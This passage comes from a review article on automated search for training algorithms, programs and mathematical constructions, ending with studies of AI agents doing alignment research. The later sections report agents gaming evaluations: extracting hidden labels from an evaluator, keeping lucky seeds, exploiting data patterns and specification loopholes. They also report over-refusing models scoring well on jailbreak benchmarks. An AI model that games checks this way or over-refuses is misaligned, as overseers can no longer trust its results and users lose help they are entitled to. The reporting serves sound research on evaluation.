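$$m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $g$ its gradient, $m$ the running average, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. If $m$ is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.1, then $c = 0.018 - 0.010 = 0.008$. Because $c$ is positive, the weight falls by $\eta$ (ignoring weight decay), as it would if $c$ were 8. Lion stores one running average per weight, and AdamW stores two.

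Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the compute for pretraining some image models by up to a factor of five. Their gains on language models were smaller, and later tests found little improvement. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so testing both at the same value puts one of them at a disadvantage. After each optimiser was tuned, Lion and the others that update each weight separately were about as fast as AdamW, with an average speed-up below 1.2 times. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites another benchmark with a similar result for Lion.

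The memory saving transfers to any network because it follows from the rule itself. The speed gain was measured on particular tasks, and it mostly disappeared on language models.

### VeLO

VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google presented in 2022, is an optimiser that is itself a neural network. It takes the gradients and the recent progress of training as input and outputs the change to each weight. They trained it on a wide range of small tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute. VeLO has no learning rate to set. On about half of the 83 tasks in their own benchmark, it was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. They acknowledged that it did poorly on models well above 500 million parameters and on runs longer than 200,000 steps.

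Fady Rezk and colleagues retested VeLO in 2023 on tasks from an independent benchmark and disagreed with most of this. VeLO needs the number of training steps in advance, and they found that this number has to be tuned like any other hyperparameter. They also found that VeLO was no faster than competing optimisers and did not reliably reach better solutions. In 2024 Benjamin Thérien and colleagues trained a learned optimiser for about 100 GPU-hours, using a scaling rule that keeps its updates stable as networks get wider. It matched or beat VeLO on wide networks, which suggests that building the right scaling into the search can help more than adding much more compute.

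The self-tuning track of AlgoPerf, a public benchmark of training algorithms, is suited to testing claims like VeLO's. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) explains that each entry must succeed on nine different workloads with one fixed set of hyperparameters.

### DiscoRL

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and a learning rule determines how the agent changes in response to its experience. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a search for such a rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*, in 2025. A second network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of the agent's experience and outputs targets. The agent then moves its own outputs towards those targets by reducing this loss (slightly simplified):

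$$L(\theta) = D(\hat{\pi}, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat{y}, y_\theta) + D(\hat{z}, z_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's policy, the probability it gives to each action. The predictions $y_\theta$ and $z_\theta$ have no meaning fixed in advance, so the search can find predictions that are useful. The hats mark the meta-network's targets, and $D$ measures the distance between two probability distributions. The search adjusts the meta-network by gradient descent so that agents learning from its targets collect more reward.

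Oh and colleagues ran the search on 57 Atari games, and the resulting rule beat all earlier rules on those games. Because that test used larger agents but the same games as the search, the stronger evidence of transfer comes from ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the search. There the rule also beat the published methods, including DeepMind's own MuZero. The choice of search tasks mattered a lot. A rule found on simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari, while a search over 103 more varied environments produced a rule that did better on some unfamiliar tasks.

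This is the best example so far of a searched learning rule that generalises. However, nearly all the environments are games, and the developers ran the comparisons themselves, as VeLO's developers did when it looked good on their benchmark.

### How claimed speed-ups shrink

Researchers have retested hand-designed optimisers much more often than searched ones, and the results show how easily a flawed comparison can exaggerate an optimiser's advantage. Wen and colleagues list ten optimisers whose inventors reported them to be 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. They tuned only the learning rate in an AdamW training recipe that many of those papers had used. This made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, so much of the claimed advantage had come from a badly tuned baseline.

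The real gains came from matrix-based optimisers such as Muon and SOAP, which take into account how the weights in a layer relate to one another. Wen and colleagues measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimiser needs. The speed-up fell from about 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. They also found that two optimisers' loss curves can cross more than once as the learning rate falls, so the optimiser that is ahead halfway through training may not be ahead at the end. A search that scores optimisers on short runs of small models would therefore overestimate the speed-up for larger models and could choose the wrong optimiser.

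Later work disputes the reason for the decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speed-up of around 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and weight decay follow a suitable scaling rule. With a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speed-up on the largest model fell below 1.1 times. If this is right, the optimiser's advantage transfers to larger models when its settings are scaled correctly.

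Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, propose a different fix, Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. In their own tests at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball kept a speed-up of 20–30%, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, however, Muon reached nearly the same loss after 3,325 steps with Hyperball as without it.

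Details of the code can also distort a comparison. *ARO* (2026) traces some unrealistically high speed-ups to experiments that stored the weights themselves in low precision. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) asks researchers to publish every value they tried, the number of trials per optimiser, and whether the baseline had the same tuning budget.

### Agents that rewrite training algorithms

Language-model agents can also look for better learning rules by editing training code. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve the code, and could check its ideas against a quick proxy score. The researchers then ran the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agent could not access.

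Scores are scaled so that 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect score. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 attempts scored below the original. About half of the edited submissions changed only settings such as hyperparameters and training length, and these averaged 0.126. Those that changed the objective, the learning rule or the data averaged 0.226. This doesn't prove that deeper changes cause better scores, because agents with more reasoning effort made more such changes and may have done everything else better too.

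The hidden evaluator protects against tuning to the final metric. But each new algorithm was tested only on the project it came from, so the benchmark doesn't show whether any of them would help with another model or dataset.

### Programs that run on real workloads

Some programs have to handle only one company's work, and the company can measure them in use. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory cannot use its spare processors, so bad assignments waste capacity. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring the machines that could take a job:

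$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processors that the job needs, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free has $c = m = 0.25$ and scores −2.5. One with 4 processors and 64 GB free has $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.125$, and scores −4.9. The first machine scores higher because the job needs equal shares of its free processors and memory.

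Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. The search had used a simulator with past workloads, so the production figure shows how well the rule transferred to later ones. The rule might recover less at another company, where jobs could need a different mix of resources.

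Novikov and colleagues published an impact report in May 2026, and Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July. The table lists the sources of some of the figures.

| Use | Reported result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Borg scheduler | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Google |
| Spanner database | 20% less excess writing to storage | Google |
| Compilers | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | Google |
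| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | Google |
| FM Logistic warehouses | 10.4% better routes | Customer, published by Google |
| Klarna model training | Speed doubled | Customer, published by Google |
| 4-by-4 complex matrices | 48 multiplications | Anyone can check |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 spheres | Anyone can check |

InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that the announcement contained no independent benchmarks. The announcement is also unlikely to include customers who got nothing from the product. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), a university laboratory says AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s model of mortality "with no prior knowledge of that literature", but the language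 models inside AlphaEvolve were probably trained on that literature.

### Kernels and short routines

A kernel tuned for one chip can be slow or unusable on another. To multiply large matrices, a kernel splits them into square tiles and loads a few at a time into a small, fast memory. With tiles of 128 by 128 numbers at two bytes each, two input tiles and one output tile take up $3 \times 128^2 \times 2 = 98{,}304$ bytes, which exactly fills 96 KB of fast memory. On a chip with only 64 KB, the kernel would need smaller tiles and would load data more often.

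AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to choose the tiles for an important kernel in Gemini's training. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel became 23% faster and that training time fell by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time, since $0.05 \times (1 - 1/1.23) \approx 0.01$. They also report a speed-up of up to 32.5% for a version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel. Google made these measurements itself, but they directly measure speed, which was the goal of the search. A new generation of chips would only require running the search again.

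AlphaDev, a DeepMind system from 2023, worked on even smaller programs. According to t3n's *Neuer KI-Agent von Google Deepmind geht die großen Probleme der Mathematik*, it turned the task into a kind of game and searched for the right moves. Each move added a processor instruction to a routine for sorting a few numbers. Three numbers have only 13 possible orders, counting ties, so a computer can test a comparison-based routine on all of them. DeepMind reported that its routines made sorting up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The routines became part of a standard C++ library. They stay correct on any processor that runs the same instructions, but their speed has to be measured again.

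### Mathematical constructions

Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method for 2-by-2 matrices takes 7 instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with $7^2 = 49$. In 2022 AlphaTensor, DeepMind's game-playing predecessor to AlphaDev, found a method that takes 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the real numbers.

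A method with 48 multiplications is correct if it satisfies these equations:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} u_{ri}\, v_{rj}\, w_{rk} = T_{ijk} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k = 1, \dots, 16$$

The numbers $u_{ri}$ and $v_{rj}$ specify which entries of the two matrices go into multiplication $r$, and $w_{rk}$ specifies how its result contributes to the answer. $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if ordinary matrix multiplication uses the product of entry $i$ of the first matrix and entry $j$ of the second in entry $k$ of the answer, and 0 otherwise. A computer can check all $16^3 = 4{,}096$ equations in an instant. If they hold, the method is correct for every pair of complex matrices of this size, so no hidden test set is needed to show that it transfers to new ones.

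Abraham Waksman published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970, but it relies on $ab = ba$, which is true for numbers but not for matrices. Unlike AlphaEvolve's method, it therefore can't be applied to blocks of a larger matrix. On matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, applying AlphaEvolve's method at all six levels of recursion needs $(48/49)^6 \approx 88\%$ as many multiplications as Strassen's method. This may not save time, because the extra additions and data movement could take longer than the multiplications saved.

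Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in roughly 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. One improvement is an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. Anyone with the coordinates can check the roughly 175,000 pairs of spheres for overlap.

### Proofs in place of tests

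Nobody can test a large quantum program today, because it is too large for existing quantum computers to run and for ordinary computers to simulate. Simulating an arbitrary program on 50 quantum bits (qubits) takes about $10^{15}$ numbers, and the count doubles with each further qubit. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore required a proof that each candidate program was correct. Its agents, based on Google's Gemini 4, wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

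The researchers first wrote a specification, with gaps for the program, its cost and the proofs. The statement to be proved has the form

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

which means that whenever program $C$ starts in a state that satisfies $P$, it ends in a state that satisfies $Q$. In a simulation for fusion research, $P$ covers every physically allowed state of 218 electrons, and $Q$ requires the result to be correct to within a stated error. The cost is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, an operation that is expensive on error-corrected machines.

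| Task | Cost of baseline | Cost of program found | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | more than $1.08 \times 10^{8}$ | $3.70 \times 10^{5}$ | more than 290 times |
| Fusion fuel | $5.42 \times 10^{15}$ | $4.59 \times 10^{14}$ | 11.8 times |
| Light-sensitive molecule | $4.98 \times 10^{15}$ | $6.06 \times 10^{14}$ | 8.22 times |
| Drug-metabolising enzyme | $1.09 \times 10^{12}$ | $4.37 \times 10^{11}$ | 2.49 times |

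The largest reduction, for arcsine, depended least on formal proof. Arcsine programs built from a restricted set of gates can be simulated on an ordinary computer, and a search that tested programs by simulation had already reduced the required resources to $4.15 \times 10^5$, about 260 times below the baseline. Lifting the restriction and relying on proofs saved another 11%. The other three programs could not have been found this way without proofs. Their baselines are also fairly strict. For the enzyme, Shirobokov and colleagues first updated the baseline with recent improvements by others. Measured against the published figure of $2.26 \times 10^{12}$, the reduction would have been 5.2 times.

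Proofs also made it safe for teams of agents to reuse one another's work without a person reading the code. In the three scientific tasks, ideas from other teams accounted for 39% of the reduction on average. An agent could still have cheated by weakening the theorem it had to prove, so a separate program compared every submission with a frozen copy of the specification. This comparison couldn't catch mistakes in the specification, which had to be revised after some agents improved their scores by exploiting the way it counted one type of gate, without improving the program.

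The cost formula is also based on assumptions about machines that don't exist yet. Shirobokov and colleagues point out that early machines may be limited more by qubits than by gates, and that other designs could run many T gates at once. Either would require a different formula, and perhaps a different program. The fusion program needs about $10^{11}$ T gates per run, whereas the first error-corrected machines should manage roughly a million operations. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that the figures come from Google, whose announcement mentions no independent evaluation. However, the proofs are public, so outsiders can at least check them.

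### Which problems suit program search

For computer systems, Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley recommend searching on problems where the improvement lies in a small, self-contained piece of code, such as a scheduler or a cache policy (*Let the Barbarians In* and an earlier 2025 study, *Barbarians at the Gate*). A protocol whose parts must change together on many machines is a poor fit. The evaluator must also rank candidates reliably and run fast enough for a search to use it many times.

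Their load balancer for language-model experts met these conditions after they closed a loophole that let candidates ignore most of the experts. The search replaced slow loops with operations on whole arrays. The resulting program balanced the load about as well as an unpublished version from a leading AI laboratory and ran about five times as fast.

Google's product has much the same requirements. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius add that the evaluator must always give the same program the same score. Most of the human work goes into that evaluator. One practitioner quoted by InfoQ attributes nearly all the published successes to well-designed environments, and thinks the language models get too much attention. An optimiser for large language models is short and easy to edit, but nobody can evaluate it quickly, because the full test is a training run that few organisations can afford even once.

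## Automated search in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. It looks like a poor fit for automated search, because nobody can measure its real goal directly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers cannot release an advanced system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

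Some researchers are trying search anyway, because they have more ideas than people to test them and a few alignment problems have a usable score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that giving those problems to agents would free people to work on vaguer ones. Anthropic published their study in April 2026 and a larger one in August.

### The weak-to-strong study

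People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem with two open language models, a "teacher" with half a billion parameters and a "student" with four billion. The main task is to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. The student learns only from the teacher's labels, many of which are wrong, and the metric is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

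$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

All three terms are scores on test examples, and the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has a PGR of $(65-60)/(80-60) = 0.25$. Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise, since a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 here.

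Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings and code. A remote evaluator returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. Their best method reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. In the example above, going from 0.23 to 0.97 would raise accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%.

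One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, works like this:

1. Ask the student, before any training, which answer it prefers, using several wordings and both orders of the answers.
2. From these preferences and the teacher's confidence, estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right.
3. Train the student on the corrected labels.
4. Use the trained student's predictions to improve the estimates, then train again.

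Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Prescribing a fixed workflow also made them less effective.

The 0.97 is not a held-out result, because the agents could submit as often as they liked, which in effect made the test set a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

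### Transfer to new tasks and to Claude

Two other tasks, in which the student had to judge whether maths solutions and pieces of code were correct, give better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two methods found on the chat data and retuned only their hyperparameters. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Anthropic says the coding score is double the human-tuned result, so the method kept about a third of its advantage there. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. It relies on the student's own untrained judgement, which is much weaker for code.

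Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only 0.5 points, within the noise. They explain that the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they measured these preferences badly, because they made the model choose with a single letter, without reasoning first. More generally, they think their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used in the search.

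The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results "vanished in production". That is true of the one method tried in production, but that method may not have been the best. Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method above, which had a PGR of 0.78.

### How the agents gamed the task

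The agents found four ways to score well without solving the problem. They exploited patterns in the data that revealed the answers, repeatedly kept the models with the luckiest random seeds, and extracted hidden labels from the evaluator. On the coding task, they ran the programs to check whether the code worked, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.

None of the authors had predicted the agents' exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

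On maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on test questions chosen to differ from the training questions, so a second test set from the same source would not have caught all of them. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat data, where they found fewer such shortcuts, and recommend testing any discovered method on entirely new datasets.

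### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct specific kinds of bad behaviour in models with two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, wrote a short paper describing its next method and submitted the code to a reviewing model. If the reviewer approved, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The rules banned benchmark data and any training text from a stronger model.

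For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. It has the same form as PGR:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents maximised the geometric mean of three to five such shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is $(0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.1)^{1/3} \approx 34\%$. If it closes none of the gap on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This makes it hard to get a high score by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

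The last column shows how much larger the model was on which Chen and colleagues later retested each fix.

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Gives in to disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
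| Social bias | Lets demographic group shape its text | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds sure when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

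A capability check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow precise instructions. Chen and colleagues calculate that the check catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and for five by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was large enough to disqualify a method, but a fall in all ten is unlikely to be chance. The first version of the paper said the methods preserved general capability, and the later version says they "largely" did.

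### Did the fixes transfer?

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. They then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and the chosen methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The most independent test was a set of audits with Petri, because nobody had used its ratings to select methods. In this open-source tool, one language model invents a scenario and talks to the target, and a judge rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length, but the improvement varied widely. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to 1. On deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or about 28% of the way, although the best method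 had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

For these two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods. On deception, a mid-ranked method was as safe as the winner, and on prompt injection the mid-ranked method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Ranking higher within the top half of the leaderboard therefore added little measurable safety, although four methods per failure are too few to be sure.

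Using several benchmarks was essential. When one team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two held-out benchmarks. Three more teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, and their gains did not generalise either. On two of those benchmarks, the highest scores came mostly from models that also refused harmless requests.

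The same shortcut appeared when agents spent a week on all ten dimensions of a broader safety audit at once, using a model with 32 billion parameters. The best acceptable method scored 21.6 on a combined scale. Another method scored 48.0 but failed a separate check for excessive refusal, and without that check the search would have returned this less helpful model.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Searching on the large model itself, as NVIDIA's Puzzle does, avoids having to transfer results from a smaller one. But Petri was the search metric this time, so no independent test supports the 65% figure. Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient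 than its production alignment procedure, but the agent had to improve only the ten failures in the audit.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers and the agents did not have equal budgets. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea but could not run it and revise it based on the score. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it as well. The geometric mean also penalises untested proposals heavily, because a method that improves all but one benchmark gets zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is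 not a direct comparison. A fairer one would let the researchers run 150 experiments too, or compare their ideas with each agent's first attempt.

Anthropic's headline result for deception is that agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several complete searches, while humans closed 20%, averaged over six individual proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The two best ideas were also closely related, since both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.

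Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the April study, however, different starting directions had helped a lot.

### What changed between the two designs

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent submits | Predictions on test examples | A trained model |
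| Metric | PGR on one dataset | Geometric mean over 3–5 benchmarks |
| Review before scoring | None | A model reads the code |
| Tests beyond the search | Maths, coding, one trial on Claude | Hidden benchmark, audits, larger models |
| Baseline in those tests | Human-tuned methods, for maths and coding | Untrained model |

The August design closes several gaps that the April agents exploited. An agent that has to submit a model can't send in labels it obtained some other way, and a shortcut in one benchmark helps little if the other scores don't improve. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had run the same model again, hoping for a higher score by chance. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to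 avoid detection.

The April study uses a stricter baseline than the August study. Beating an untrained model on a new benchmark shows that the safety training works, but not that the search found anything better than an ordinary published method. Most of the August agents' methods came from the literature. On sycophancy, for example, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a known technique. Comparing the results with a standard version of that technique, tuned with the same compute, would show how much the search added.

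### Can evaluation become the main job?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Their results support this for problems that already have a score, because the agents produced ideas faster than people could and most of the difficulties came from the evaluator.

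Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that good evaluations will be available for the most important questions. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe. Making that decision involves tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically unreliable, such as working out how far a test result from a weak model applies to a stronger one. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, even if no agent intends harm. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most fields, but here a mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

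A second difficulty is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a system is secretly pursuing its own goals, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption, and there is still a 10% chance that it is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The probability is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, although no individual paper contains an error. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same assumptions.

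Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is comparatively safe to automate because fixes are evaluated on benchmarks chosen in advance rather than by open-ended human judgement. This answers the objection only for the question of whether a score rose. People still have to judge whether the benchmarks represent the behaviour that matters, and the deception audits show how much the two can differ.

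The deeper disagreement is over whether success on measurable problems can help with tasks that nobody can score. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would help agents learn such tasks. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody could check directly whether the training had carried over, because nobody can evaluate performance on the real task. The April study could measure transfer to coding only because it had the correct labels. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that agents' errors will be harder to spot than human ones, but they don't measure this. The researchers in the April study did not predict the exploits but caught the ones they report.

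### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no metric to optimise. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data that a model such as TabPFN was built to handle. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each question. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

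Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents completed the engineering without help, except for a software fault that the researchers had to fix, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned the ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. On the second question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had spent less than half of their model budget. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents willingly gave up claims that their data didn't support.

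A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. But the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

The August agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the same model did well with a score to raise and badly without one, though the tasks differed in many other ways. Having another model review each draft could supply a score, and the agents in this study had such reviewers. Their own reviewing model never recommended acceptance, but because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether it would have recognised a good one. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its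 verdict too much weight.
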